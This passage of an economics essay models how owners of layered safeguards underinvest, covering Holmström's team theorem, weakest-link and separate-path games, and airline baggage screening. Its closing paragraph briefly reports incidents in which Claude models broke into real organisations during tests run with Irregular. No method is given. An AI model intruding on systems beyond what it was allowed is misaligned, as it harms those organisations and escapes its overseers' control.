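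Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard. The table applies both rules, assuming that guards act independently and that one success is enough.

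| Guards | Sagan: each guard | Sagan: whole force | Bunn: each guard | Bunn: whole force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 64% | 87% |
| 3 | 45% | 83% | 54% | 90% |
| 4 | 30% | 76% | 46% | 92% |
| 5 | 15% | 56% | 39% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 91% |

Bunn thought a multiplicative decline more plausible, since many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not believe that six guards are useless. Cheng's model gives this view some support. With rising unit costs, each guard's chance of finding an error falls from 90% to 78% and then to 68%, a drop of about 13% with each added guard. Guards who respond to incentives in this way reduce their effort gradually but never stop altogether.

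Bunn also listed reasons why larger forces might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a stronger force might persuade them to fight. A larger force can also have two people present at every critical task, so that no insider acts alone. Other effects support Sagan's argument without involving free riding. If managers lengthen shifts or hire in a hurry, they get tired or poorly vetted guards, and Bunn cites interviews suggesting this had happened at some plants.

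No public data existed on how strong any of these effects were. Bunn proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities must undergo, but guards know when a test is taking place and, as he acknowledged, are less likely to shirk then than on an ordinary night.

In simulation, too, the effect of shirking depends on the conditions. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) models managers who keep hiring guards until they think security is adequate. Shirking alone wasted guards but did not make security worse in the long run. It did more damage when combined with the risk of infiltration, because managers hired more guards to make up for the shirkers and so gave terrorists more chances to get in. The long-run result for shirking alone depends on the assumption that no guard's effectiveness falls below 55%. Even with that assumption, a force 20% above its normal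 size has only 84% of its normal strength in the model. It needs roughly 75% more guards than normal to recover, so a manager who added a few guards and then stopped would have made security worse.

### Less effort is not always too little

In these models, owners do take less care when there is a backup layer, but that alone doesn't mean they underinvest. When a second layer catches some of the errors, the first needs less care, so a planner who wanted the cheapest protection would reduce care there too.

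Suppose that a crash does $100 million of damage in total and that each of Cheng's guards would have to pay all of it, as might happen if a court held each of them fully liable. Society wants to minimise

a₀ · m₁m₂…mₙ · B + c(m₁) + c(m₂) + … + c(mₙ)

When guard *i* changes his miss rate, only one of the cost terms changes, so society's condition for the best mᵢ is the same as the guard's own. With rising unit costs, the equilibrium is the social optimum for any number of guards. A lone guard leaves an expected loss of $10 million and spends $9 million on effort, for a total of $19 million. Two guards who kept their miss rates at 10% would reduce the expected loss to $1 million but spend $18 million, for the same total. If each lets his miss rate rise to 21.5%, the total falls to $11.9 million, so preventing them from slackening would waste money.

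If each guard instead has a separate loss of $100 million, a crash costs society $200 million and each guard ignores half of that. The optimum is then for two guards to let through 2.9% of errors, but in equilibrium they let through 4.6%. They do underinvest, but the gap is much smaller than it seems when 4.6% is compared with the 1% they would let through at their old level of effort.

The same distinction applies to the five owners in the running example. Their 1% risk is five times the optimum if an accident costs each of them $100 million, but it is optimal if there is only one loss of $100 million and each owner would have to pay it in full. The owners' effort and risk are the same in both cases, so an observer would have to know who bears which losses to tell the cases apart.

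When the unit cost of care falls with practice, one guard should do all the work. Two guards who share it cost $26.1 million together, while one guard working alone costs $19 million and lets through only 1% of errors. The two guards each satisfy society's condition, but this means only that no small change by one guard would help, not that the arrangement is the cheapest overall.

This better arrangement is also an equilibrium. If one guard keeps his miss rate at 1%, a colleague's first bit of effort would burden him ten times as much as it benefited him, so he does nothing. Having the second guard therefore neither improves nor reduces safety.

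The equal split is also unstable. Suppose both guards have settled at a failure rate of 21.5% and one slips to 25%. The other's best reply is to improve to 16%. The first can then relax to 39%, the second improves to 6.6%, and the first stops working, leaving his colleague at 1%. Guards who can observe each other would therefore tend to drift towards this safer arrangement, while those who cannot may stay at the equal split, each assuming the other is doing his half. Cheng's result that an extra guard makes a system more dangerous is thus most convincing where effort is hidden and nobody has said who is in charge.

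### The case for a second responsible owner

In all these models, somebody is willing to work. The case for a second owner is stronger when a single owner might not be. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, studies a politician who decides how many government agencies should handle one task, when the agencies choose their own policies or effort and may not share the politician's goals. Ting finds that duplication can help when the agencies' preferences differ from the politician's. It helps less if even one agency largely shares the politician's aims, and several agencies may then achieve less than one because of the collective action problem, in which each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Duplication can also be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency. A second owner may therefore help a lot when the person in charge cannot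 tell who is committed, but adds little once they have found a committed owner.

Computer scientists who study groups of AI agents disagree about the same question. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, treat an agent as responsible for a harm if it had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. In one example, two factories can each pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. They regard shared responsibility as a defect in general, because each party can blame the other and bystanders may leave the problem to somebody else.

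A year later, Naumov helped make the opposite case in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026). Mohsen and Naumov propose that at least k agents should be responsible for every harmful outcome, which they call k-oversight. In their example, there are six factories and three lakes. Each factory must discharge waste into one of two lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories choose it. If one AI agent decides for all six factories, nobody else can prevent its mistakes. If two agents control three factories each, either can keep all the fish alive by sending one load to each lake, whatever the other does. This protects the lakes against one rogue agent. In general, oversight by k + 1 agents protects them against k rogue agents acting together.

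Mohsen and Naumov also prove that whenever some division of control among any number of agents achieves k-oversight, a division among exactly k agents does too, and they give an efficient procedure for finding one. This matters if owners slacken as their number grows, because a designer who wants double protection can use two owners and avoid the free riding that a third would add. However, their model has no costs or payoffs, so it can identify who could have prevented a harm but not whether they would have made the effort.

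Suppose that each owner in the running example has a 5% chance of being a rogue who makes no effort, for reasons unrelated to incentives. With one owner, the system fails whenever that owner is a rogue and 1% of the time otherwise, for a total risk of just under 6%. Now add a second owner with the same stake and the same chance of being a rogue. If neither knows whether the other is working, each careful owner puts in about 2.5 units of effort instead of 4.6, and its safeguard fails 8% of the time. The system then fails only 1.6% of the time, so the second owner makes it nearly four times as safe even though each careful owner cuts its effort by almost half.

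Doubt about the other owner increases effort here, whereas under a weakest link it discouraged effort. Two owners who trusted each other completely would put in 2.3 units each if they shared the work equally, but either could leave all of it to the other. A 5% chance that the other is doing nothing makes each owner work slightly harder and rules out the equilibria in which one does nothing. Only experiments with double checks can show whether people ease off as much as the model predicts. The gain also depends on the two owners failing independently. If whatever makes one stop working usually stops the other too, the risk rises back towards 6%.

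## The view that shared losses cause underinvestment whatever the layers

In the running example, a second owner made the system safer partly because it brought its own $100 million stake. In many partnerships, a newcomer instead takes over part of a loss that someone else bore. Each owner then has less reason to take care than a single owner would. Economists developed this argument about pay before applying it to accidents.

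In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, a 1972 article on why firms exist, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. The weight loaded in a day measures the pair's output but not each man's contribution. A man who eases off gets all the extra rest but shares the lost output with his partner. Alchian and Demsetz thought such a team would want a monitor who watches the workers and can replace them. The monitor keeps whatever is left after paying the workers, which gives him a reason to watch closely.

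In Holmström's model, the outsider can instead take money out of the team or put money in, so the members' shares no longer have to add up to what they produced. To do this, he needs to observe only the team's total output.

### Why no balanced split works

In Holmström's model, member *i* of a team makes an effort xᵢ at a cost cᵢ(xᵢ). The members' efforts produce an output worth y, which rises smoothly with each effort. A sharing rule pays member *i* sᵢ(y), and under a balanced budget these payments sum to y.

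Effort is efficient when a little more of it would add exactly as much to output as it costs:

∂y/∂xᵢ = cᵢ′(xᵢ)

A member choosing for itself counts only the extra output that it gets to keep, so it stops where

sᵢ′(y) · ∂y/∂xᵢ = cᵢ′(xᵢ)

Here sᵢ′(y) is the member's share of an extra dollar of output. The two conditions agree only if this share is 1, and efficiency requires that for every member. But under a balanced budget the members' shares of the extra dollar add up to 1, so two or more members cannot each have a share of 1.

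In his notes on Holmström, Border calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules. A rule could have a jump, such as a bonus that everyone forfeits if output falls slightly short of a target. The full proof rules out those schemes too, by comparing the penalties needed to deter shirking with the money available to pay them.

Suppose that five owners in the running example divide a single loss of $100 million, that their efforts add up, and that each contributes to the best total of 4.6 units. Somebody can measure the system's overall risk exactly but not each owner's effort. If one owner cuts its effort by 0.1 units, it saves $0.1 million and raises the expected loss by $0.105 million. To deter the cut, the rule must charge that owner at least $0.1 million more. Since any of the five could have made the cut, the rule must charge each of them that much more,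 or at least $0.5 million in total. Under a balanced budget, their total charges can rise only by the extra $0.105 million.

Making the cut smaller does not help. As it shrinks, the saving from the cut approaches the extra loss it causes, so deterring n members takes n times the money available.

### One loss divided, or a full loss for each owner

For safeguard owners, the output is the loss they avoid, and the sharing rule determines who pays after an accident. Since an accident either happens or does not, a contract can set only two payments for each owner. Under a balanced budget, the payments add up to $100 million after an accident and to zero otherwise, though some owners may pay others even then. An owner's stake is the difference between its two payments. The stakes therefore add up to $100 million under any such contract, so an elaborate contract can do no more than a simple percentage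 split.

Iwata, in *Team production and constant share*, similarly proves for teams in general that constant shares can sustain any level of performance that a balanced rule can. Dai and Toikka (2022), in *Robust Incentives for Teams*, find that when the person writing the contract does not know everything the members might do, the balanced contract with the best guaranteed result also gives members fixed shares of profit, though they still free ride.

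With an equal split among n owners, each has a stake of 100/n, and adds effort until

(100/n) · e^(−X) = 1, so e^(−X) = n/100

where X is the owners' total effort. The social optimum stays at 1%, because there is still only one loss of $100 million to prevent. In the earlier calculations for this combination rule, every owner lost $100 million of its own.

| Owners | One loss divided: risk in equilibrium | One loss divided: optimum | Full loss for each: risk in equilibrium | Full loss for each: optimum |
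|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

*Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen 2005) treats both cases, a team whose members divide their output and a public good whose whole output benefits every player. Adding owners makes the system more dangerous only when they divide a loss. The two cases are easy to confuse because in both, the equilibrium risk is n times the optimum and the waste is n − 1 − ln n in millions of dollars, or $2.4 million for five owners.

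Many accidents involve both kinds of loss. When a website is hacked, a tester and a developer might split the repair bill. Each could also lose its reputation, and the damage to one does not reduce the damage to the other. Adding a firm to the chain could therefore weaken the incentive from the bill without affecting the incentive from reputation.

Unequal shares are better than equal ones in the running example. If the owners split the $100 million loss 67%, 30% and 3%, as the judge divided the fault for Deepwater Horizon, the owner with 67% would do all the work and leave a risk of 1.5%. An equal three-way split would leave 3%. If one owner bore the whole loss, it would reduce the risk to the optimal 1%. This does not contradict Holmström's theorem, which applies when efficiency requires some effort from every member. In the example, a unit of effort costs the same whoever supplies it,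 so one owner can do all the work.

Concentrating the loss works badly when several people's care is needed. In an example with two of Cheng's guards, each additional unit of care costs a guard more than the last, and the expected loss is $100 million if neither looks for errors.

| How the guards divide the loss | Miss rates | Errors that get past both | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 21.5% and 21.5% | 4.6% | 11.9 |
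| Half each | 27.1% and 27.1% | 7.4% | 12.7 |
| All on one guard | 10% and 100% | 10% | 19.0 |

The equal split is the best available division, but it still falls short of the optimum. To reach the optimum, each guard would have to bear the whole loss, so together they would pay $200 million for $100 million of damage.

### Breaking the budget

Holmström's remedy is to let the members' total pay differ from the output. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed amount bᵢ if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short. Each bᵢ exceeds that member's cost of efficient effort, and the bᵢ sum to less than the efficient output. A member who shirks even slightly saves a little effort but loses all its pay, so no member gains by shirking alone.

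A small penalty can be enough when somebody can measure the overall result exactly. Suppose the two guards split the loss equally and an inspector measures the share of errors that gets past both. If one guard keeps to a miss rate of 21.5%, the other does best by letting his rise to 30.5%, which gains him $0.4 million. Fining each guard $0.5 million whenever the measured share exceeds 4.6% makes that unprofitable. The fines must go to an outsider, because if each guard's fine went to the other, neither would lose anything.

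Rasmusen explains that the scheme works because the smallest lapse by any member forfeits the whole reward. If luck affects the output, or if members do not know exactly what level they have to reach, a small lapse only slightly raises the chance of missing the target, and free riding returns.

Holmström extended group penalties to uncertain outcomes. Each member receives a fixed share of output and pays a penalty if output falls below a threshold. The team can come close to efficiency if very low output is overwhelmingly more likely when somebody has shirked. The threshold can then be set so low that diligent members almost never pay, and the penalty set high enough to still deter shirking.

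For accidents, a penalty can raise each owner's stake to the full loss. Suppose five owners divide a $100 million loss equally and each also owes an outsider $80 million after an accident. Each then has $100 million at stake, and together they reduce the risk from 5% to the optimal 1%. Each owner's expected penalty is $0.8 million, and the outsider could pay each owner that amount in advance without weakening anyone's incentive. The scheme requires owners who can pay $100 million each and an outsider who will not welcome accidents despite collecting the penalties.

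### Balanced rules that identify or frighten the shirker

In Holmström's model, an outsider must receive the fines because any member could have shirked. Miller (1997), in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, changes one assumption by letting a single partner see what at least one other partner does. With three or more partners, a balanced budget can then produce efficient effort without unlimited penalties.

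In one of Miller's schemes, the observer reports whether the partners it can see have done enough. It earns a little extra for reporting a problem only if output is going to fall short. After a bad report, the observed partners lose their shares to the rest of the team. If the report is good but output is still low, the unobserved partners lose theirs. The scheme fails with only two partners, because any fine on the observed partner would go to the observer, who could shirk and blame the other. Miller's model also leaves out luck, so low output always means that somebody shirked, whereas a developer that could read its tester's logs would still have to distinguish carelessness from bad luck.

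More detailed measurements can also help. *Joint Production in Teams* finds that efficiency is almost always achievable with balanced budgets and limited penalties if the number of separate outputs exceeds the total number of choices made by the n members, divided by n − 1. When each owner chooses one level of effort, two owners need three separate measures, and three or more owners need two. A record of near misses might therefore help alongside a record of accidents, provided that lapses by different owners affect the two records differently.

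A balanced rule can prevent shirking even without evidence about who shirked, if the team members dislike risk. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) proposes choosing one member at random after a bad result, taking all that this member can pay, and giving it to the others. In an alternative he calls a "massacre", everyone but one random member pays. The money stays within the team, but members work to avoid the gamble if they are cautious enough or have enough to lose. Rasmusen finds that the massacre works whenever any balanced contract does. In his model nobody ever has to pay, because full effort guarantees a good result. Safeguard owners, however, would face the lottery after an accident that careful work had failed to prevent, and their dread of it would make them worse off.

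### The exact weakest link

Holmström's proof breaks down under a weakest link, even with no outsider and no information about who shirked. Let two owners face a single loss L, with effort costing them c₁ and c₂ per unit. As before, the social optimum is a common effort x, where

L · e^(−x) = c₁ + c₂

If owner *i* bears a share sᵢ of the loss, the highest effort that it is willing to match satisfies

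sᵢ · L · e^(−x) = cᵢ

Dividing this equation by the one before it gives the share that makes the owner's preferred effort the same as society's:

sᵢ = cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂)

These shares add up to 1, so the budget balances. When the unit cost varies with effort, the same formula holds using each owner's marginal cost at the optimum.

Suppose the loss is $100 million and a unit of effort costs one owner $1 million and the other $3 million. The optimal risk is 4%. If they split the loss equally, the first owner would go down to 2% but the second would stop at 6%, so the risk is 6%. If the first bears 25% of the loss and the second 75%, both would stop at 4%. The owner whose effort is more expensive needs the larger share of the loss, since otherwise it would stop too early and leave the risk too high. If their costs are identical, an equal split is optimal.

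Penalties could not deter all five owners in the earlier example, but they can deter both owners here. If either owner cuts its effort by 0.1 units from the optimum, the expected loss rises by $0.42 million. The cut would save one owner $0.1 million and the other $0.3 million, so deterring both takes $0.4 million, which the extra loss covers. At the optimum here, the last unit of safety is worth what both owners together pay for it, whereas under total effort it is worth what one of them pays.

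Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, give a condition that covers both cases. Miller's restatement of it can be rearranged as follows. Take any output y below the efficient output y*, and let xᵢ(y) be the effort at which member *i* alone, with everyone else working efficiently, would bring output down to y. A balanced rule can sustain efficiency if and only if, for every such y,

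Σ [cᵢ(xᵢ*) − cᵢ(xᵢ(y))] ≤ y* − y

The left side adds up what each member would save by shirking alone, and the right side is the output lost when one member shirks. Under a weakest link, output falls to y whether one member cuts back or all of them do, so the left side equals the team's total saving if everyone cut back together. Starting from the efficient level, that saving cannot exceed the lost output, so the condition always holds. When output responds smoothly to each member's effort, the condition fails for small cuts.

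Legros and Matthews conclude that free riding may harm partnerships less than economists had thought. Their condition also holds in most cases where members choose from a finite list of actions, because nobody can then shirk by just a little. Suppose two owners can each run a $2 million check that misses 10% of faults, and a fault that both miss costs $100 million. Skipping one check raises the expected loss by $9 million. If the owners split losses equally, the one who skips saves $2 million but bears $4.5 million of the added loss, so both keep checking. A safeguard that an owner either performs or skips is thus easier to sustain than one that it can perform a little less thoroughly each month.

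They also show that smooth partnerships can come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally does too little on purpose. When that partner does nothing, output below what the other could produce alone with full effort proves that the other shirked too. Such proof is rare, so the fine must be large, and Miller notes that the fine grows without limit as the partnership approaches full efficiency. The method requires an output that can take many values, so it cannot identify the careless owner from an accident record that shows only whether the system failed.

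In the weakest-link model, the right shares make the optimum an equilibrium, but every lower level of common effort is an equilibrium too. The result also requires each link to have a single owner. *Efficiency in complementary partnerships with competition* (Sand 2005) studies a network platform that needs content from two rival firms, whose efforts add up. Output is the smaller of the platform's contribution and the combined content. If the three firms are equally productive and have the same costs, efficient effort requires the platform to receive two thirds of the output and each content firm one third, which adds up to more than the whole output. A chain of safeguards would have the same problem if two reviewers backed each other up at one link.

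Sand also reports a 2001 paper by Hvide on weakest-link partnerships, which finds that members can avoid free riding if chance affects the joint output but not if it affects each member's own productivity. The running example assumes that the system's risk depends only on the lowest effort. If two safeguards instead fail independently and either failure causes the accident, more effort by either owner always reduces the risk a little, so output is smooth again and Holmström's theorem applies. With one $100 million loss and a cost of $1 million per unit of effort for each owner, the optimal risk is about 2% in both versions. An equal split of the loss achieves this under the exact weakest link, but leaves a risk of 4% when the safeguards fail independently.

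## Do real safeguards combine as a weakest link, a sum or a backup?

On Anarchia, a neighbour's effort makes a citizen's own effort worthwhile, whereas Cheng's guards relax because a colleague's effort makes theirs less necessary. Which description fits a real system depends on how the value of one owner's next unit of effort changes when another owner does more. The two efforts are complements if the value rises and substitutes if it falls. In Varian's notation, owner 1's next unit is worth v₁ · ∂P/∂x₁, so the test is whether this rises or falls as x₂ increases.

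Suppose two owners in the running example would each lose $100 million in an accident, and one is deciding whether to raise its effort from 2 units to 3. The table shows how much the extra unit would cut that owner's expected loss if both safeguards must fail before an accident happens (successive barriers), if either failure is enough (separate paths), and if the safeguards form an exact weakest link.

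| Other owner's effort | Successive barriers | Separate paths | Exact weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | $3.1m | $5.4m | 0 |
| 3 units | $0.4m | $8.1m | $8.6m |

Effort costs $1 million a unit. With successive barriers, the owner buys the third unit only if the other owner has made little effort, so their efforts are substitutes. In the other two columns their efforts are complements, much more strongly under the exact weakest link, where the third unit is worthless unless the other owner matches it.

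### Barriers one behind another

In layers of protection analysis, chemical engineers estimate how often a dangerous event starts and multiply that by each successive barrier's chance of failing. If a tank overfills once in ten years and two independent barriers each fail one time in a hundred, a spill should happen about once in 100,000 years. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* gives a similar example, in which a leak can occur only if two detectors and a bund (a wall that contains spills) all fail.

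Multiplying the barriers' failure rates gives the right answer if those rates don't change when the barriers are combined. But when different firms own the barriers, each firm's spending depends on what it believes about the others. In the running example, an owner would hold a lone barrier to a 1% failure rate, and two such barriers would let through one accident in 10,000. Two owners who know about each other leave a risk of 1% in equilibrium, a hundred times as much. An engineer who measured each barrier before its owner learned of the other, then multiplied the rates, would underestimate the risk.

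Multiplying the failure probabilities also requires the barriers to fail independently. If one shock of unpredictable size hits all the barriers at once, and a barrier with x units of effort fails with probability e^(−x), they all fail only if the shock is too big for the strongest one. This is the best-shot rule, under which weaker barriers add no protection.

### Separate paths

Now suppose that five firms each guard one connection between a shared network and the internet, and an intruder who gets through any connection costs each firm $100 million. The network stays safe only if every connection holds:

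P = (1 − e^(−x₁)) · (1 − e^(−x₂)) · … · (1 − e^(−x₅))

Let f be the chance that any one connection fails. An owner's extra effort matters only if the other four connections hold, which happens with probability (1 − f)⁴, so each owner stops where

100 · f · (1 − f)⁴ = 1

This gives f = 1.04%, and the chance that at least one of the five fails is 5.1%. A planner would count all five owners' losses and set 500 · f · (1 − f)⁴ = 1, which gives f = 0.2% and a total risk of 1.0%. Each owner puts in 4.56 units, almost the 4.61 it would choose if it were alone, yet the total risk is five times the planner's. With ten owners the risk is 10.5%, while the planner's optimum is still about 1%.

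Such a system differs from an exact weakest link, though people often call it one because a single bad connection can ruin everything. On separate paths, an owner who improves its connection makes all the others safer even if they do nothing, but ignores that benefit. Under an exact weakest link, the others gain only if they raise their own efforts too. The best equilibrium of the exact weakest link is also the optimum, and it leaves a risk of only 1%.

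Owners also respond less to one another's cuts when the paths are separate. If four of the five drop to 3 units, the fifth would still put in 4.4, because its own connection remains a way in. Under an exact weakest link, it would follow them down to 3. Coordination failure is therefore less likely on separate paths. Five owners who started at 1 unit each would climb to 4.56, and they would give up altogether only if they started below about 0.4 units. Under an exact weakest link, they would have no reason to leave any common level below 4.6.

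Which version applies depends on whether one event tests all the safeguards. When the sea rises around Anarchia, the same flood reaches every dyke and gets in only if it is higher than the lowest one. If each dyke faced its own unrelated flood, the separate-paths version would apply.

### Airlines that exchange baggage

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies a milder case of separate paths. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but it usually has no time to examine bags transferred from other airlines. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. It was in a bag that had started in Malta and that neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow airport had inspected.

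In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, an airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. An explosion costs the victim 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of 200, so it is worth the cost. If the other airline does not screen, there is a 10% chance that a bomb from it will destroy the plane anyway. They assume that a second bomb would add nothing to the loss, so screening is then worth only 180, and the airline does not screen. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and each pays 185, and one in which neither screens and each expects to lose 280.

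With more airlines, a few that screen can lead the rest to do the same. If ten airlines faced these numbers and a transferred bag was equally likely to go to any of the other nine, screening would be worth its cost to an airline once three of the others screened, and the rest would then follow. In a more general paper, also titled *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) give conditions under which a whole group tips from low to full investment in this way.

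The airlines' efforts are only weak complements, since one airline's decision changes the value of the other's screening by a tenth. Kunreuther and Heal expect a much stronger effect in a computer network, where a virus can easily spread from one machine to the rest, or in a block of flats, where a fire can start in any flat. In these cases, an owner's incentive to protect their own machine or flat approaches zero as the number of unprotected neighbours grows.

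A change of procedure can also turn safeguards from complements into substitutes. El Al, unlike other airlines at the time, screened the bags it received from other carriers. A bomb then had to pass two checks, one at each airline, and each check made the other less valuable. El Al's extra check protected it from a careless partner, much as a dyke along the inland boundary would protect a citizen of Anarchia. If every airline did the same, though, each could screen less and rely on the others.

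### The games behind the rules

Hausken (2002), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Game Theory*, sorted systems by the game their owners play. He found that series systems, which work only if every part works, often correspond to the coordination game. Parallel systems, which need only one working part, often correspond to chicken or the battle of the sexes. Summation systems, where contributions add up, often correspond to the prisoner's dilemma. The terms can mislead, because the Open University course describes barriers that must all fail before an accident happens as working "in series," while Hausken would call them parallel.

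Suppose that each of two owners can spend $40 million on its part of a system and loses $100 million if the system fails. In a series system, spending is worthwhile only if the other owner spends too, so either both spend or neither does. In a parallel system, one owner's spending is enough, and each would prefer that the other pay. For a summation system, suppose instead that each owner's spending cuts the expected losses of both owners by $30 million apiece. Neither will spend $40 million to save itself $30 million, although that spending would save the two of them $60 million in total.

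In this last game, an owner gains $30 million from spending whatever the other does, so the two efforts are neither complements nor substitutes. Free riding does not require an owner to work less when the other works harder. Under the total-effort rule in the running example, the efforts are substitutes because each further unit removes less risk than the one before, so one owner's effort reduces the gain from the other's.

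Diminishing returns can have this effect even when the smallest contribution matters most. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call a good "weaker-link" if an increase in the smaller contribution does more than an equal increase in the larger one. They think such goods are more common than exact weakest links, and give crop pests and computer viruses as examples. Weaker-link goods usually resemble complements, but one of Arce and Sandler's examples does not.

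In that example, two countries can each contribute up to two units, at a cost of 2 per unit. One unit from a single country is worth 3 to each of them, one unit from both is worth 4, and two units from both are worth 8. If one country contributes a unit, the other would gain only 1 by matching it, which is less than the cost. In equilibrium, one country contributes one unit and the other contributes nothing. The contributor has a net gain of 1 and the other country 3, although each would have a net gain of 4 if both contributed two units. If a lone unit is worth only 2 and a few other values change slightly, two units each becomes an equilibrium. Someone who knew only that the smallest effort mattered most could not tell which case applied.

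### Systems that are almost a weakest link

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, used one formula to move gradually between the pure rules. In its simplest form, the overall level is

G = (x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ equals 1, G is the ordinary sum of the efforts. G approaches the smallest effort as ρ becomes very negative and the largest effort as ρ becomes very large.

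Cornes and Hartley found that a system that is almost an exact weakest link can do worse than an exact one. Under their assumptions, for each finite negative ρ, only one equilibrium provides a positive level of the good. When players are identical and ρ falls towards minus infinity, that equilibrium approaches one of the many equilibria of the exact weakest link, but a worse one than Hirshleifer expected people to choose. It also gets worse as more players join.

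When all n players make equal effort, a player who cuts back slightly under the exact weakest-link rule lowers the overall level by the full amount of the cut. Under a rule that only approximates the weakest link, the same cut lowers the level by about 1/n as much, so each player has about 1/n of the incentive to keep up effort. In the running example, five owners would stop reducing risk at 5% instead of 1%, about the same as five owners of separate paths.

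In one of Cornes and Hartley's examples, each player divides an income of 100 between private spending and the public good, and its payoff is its private spending multiplied by the overall level of the good. In the best equilibrium of the exact weakest link, every player contributes 50, however many players there are. In the limiting case, each player contributes 33 when there are two players, 17 when there are five and 9 when there are ten.

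The best-shot result depends much less on the rule being exact. Cornes and Hartley show, for a common type of preference, that once ρ is large enough the equilibria are the same as under the exact best-shot rule, apart from borderline cases: one player does all the work and the others contribute nothing. Free riding on a backup therefore still occurs when the backup is only approximately a best shot, while Hirshleifer's more hopeful result needs the weakest link to be exact or very nearly so.

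They also found that the player who would otherwise do the work may gain by paying somebody else to do it. For example, two players might each have an income of 8 and the same kind of payoff as before. If one contributes 4 and the other nothing, their payoffs are 16 and 32. If the first instead gives 4 of its income to the second, the second will choose to contribute 6. The transfer settles who does the work and raises the payoffs to 24 and 36.

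### Attackers who look for the softest path

Thieves and hackers choose their targets, unlike floods. Kunreuther and Heal treat the chance of a bomb as fixed, though they acknowledge that terrorists may respond to the airlines' precautions.

Suppose that four of five owners on separate paths put in 4.6 units of effort and the fifth puts in 2, so four paths fail 1% of the time and one fails 13.5% of the time. An attacker who tries one path at random gets in 3.5% of the time. An attacker who knows the owners' efforts picks the weakest path and gets in 13.5% of the time, so only the smallest effort matters and the system becomes an exact weakest link. An attacker who tries all five paths gets in 16.9% of the time.

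For any given levels of effort, an attacker who finds the weakest path does more harm than one who picks a path at random. But the owners may respond to the first attacker by taking more care. Against a random attacker, each of the five owners knows that its path has only a one in five chance of being tested, so it reduces its failure rate only to 5%. Against an attacker who always finds the weakest path, an owner who takes less care than the others becomes the target, so all five can sustain a failure rate of 1%. They can also get stuck at any higher failure rate, as in every exact weakest-link model.

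This discipline disappears if the attacker is slightly less perceptive. If the chance of choosing a path rises smoothly with its softness, five equally careful owners each expect one fifth of the attacks, and a small cut in one owner's effort raises that owner's share only slightly. The equilibrium risk returns to 5% however well the attacker tells soft paths from hard ones, unless it does so perfectly. Cornes and Hartley's near-weakest links behave the same way.

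Kunreuther and Heal mention an extreme case of hidden effort, the LoJack system for recovering stolen cars. Criminals cannot detect it, so one driver's purchase helps protect other drivers, and people buy too little of it. When protection is visible and each victim bears its own loss, owners may instead spend too much, because each can gain by being slightly harder to attack than its neighbour.

### Five owners under every rule

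The table compares the rules for five identical owners in the running example. In the "full loss" columns, an accident costs each owner $100 million. In the "divided loss" columns, the owners split a total cost of $100 million equally. Each figure is the chance that the system fails.

| How the safeguards combine | Full loss: equilibrium | Full loss: optimum | Divided loss: equilibrium | Divided loss: optimum |
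|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must fail, independently (total effort) | 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| All must fail, one shock tests them all (best shot) | 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 1% |
| Any failure is enough, independently (separate paths) | 5.1% | 1.0% | 28.8% | 5.1% |
| One path, chosen at random, is tested | 5% | 1% | 25% | 5% |
| One shock tests every path, or an attacker finds the softest (weakest link) | 1% at best | 1% | 5% at best | 5% |

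In every row except the last, the equilibrium risk is at least five times the optimum. This ratio is about the same whether the efforts are complements or substitutes, because it comes from each owner counting only its own fifth of the benefit. The money wasted does differ. With full losses, the owners of successive barriers together bear $2.4 million more than necessary, and the owners of separate paths bear $12.3 million more. When the owners divide one loss, separate paths are the most dangerous arrangement in the table, slightly worse than a single path tested at random, and the waste is $14.5 million.

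The test is more useful for predicting how the owners will respond to a change. Suppose that an accident costs each owner $100 million and a regulator forces one of five owners of successive barriers to put in 3 units of effort. The other four cut their combined effort to 1.6 units, and the risk stays at 1%. If the regulator forces one of five owners on separate paths up to 6 units, the others increase their effort very slightly, and the risk falls from 5.1% to 4.3%. A rule aimed at a single owner can therefore reduce the risk on separate paths, but it doesn't reduce the risk on successive barriers unless it demands more effort than all the owners would have supplied together.

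### The outside tests of 2026

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies may provide too little AI safety because they pay the costs themselves and cannot capture all the benefits. They add that companies, countries and research institutions may each rely on the others' investments. This argument fits every row of the table except the last, so it does not show how any particular set of safeguards combines. Enough detail has been published to try to work this out for the incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations during tests run with Irregular.

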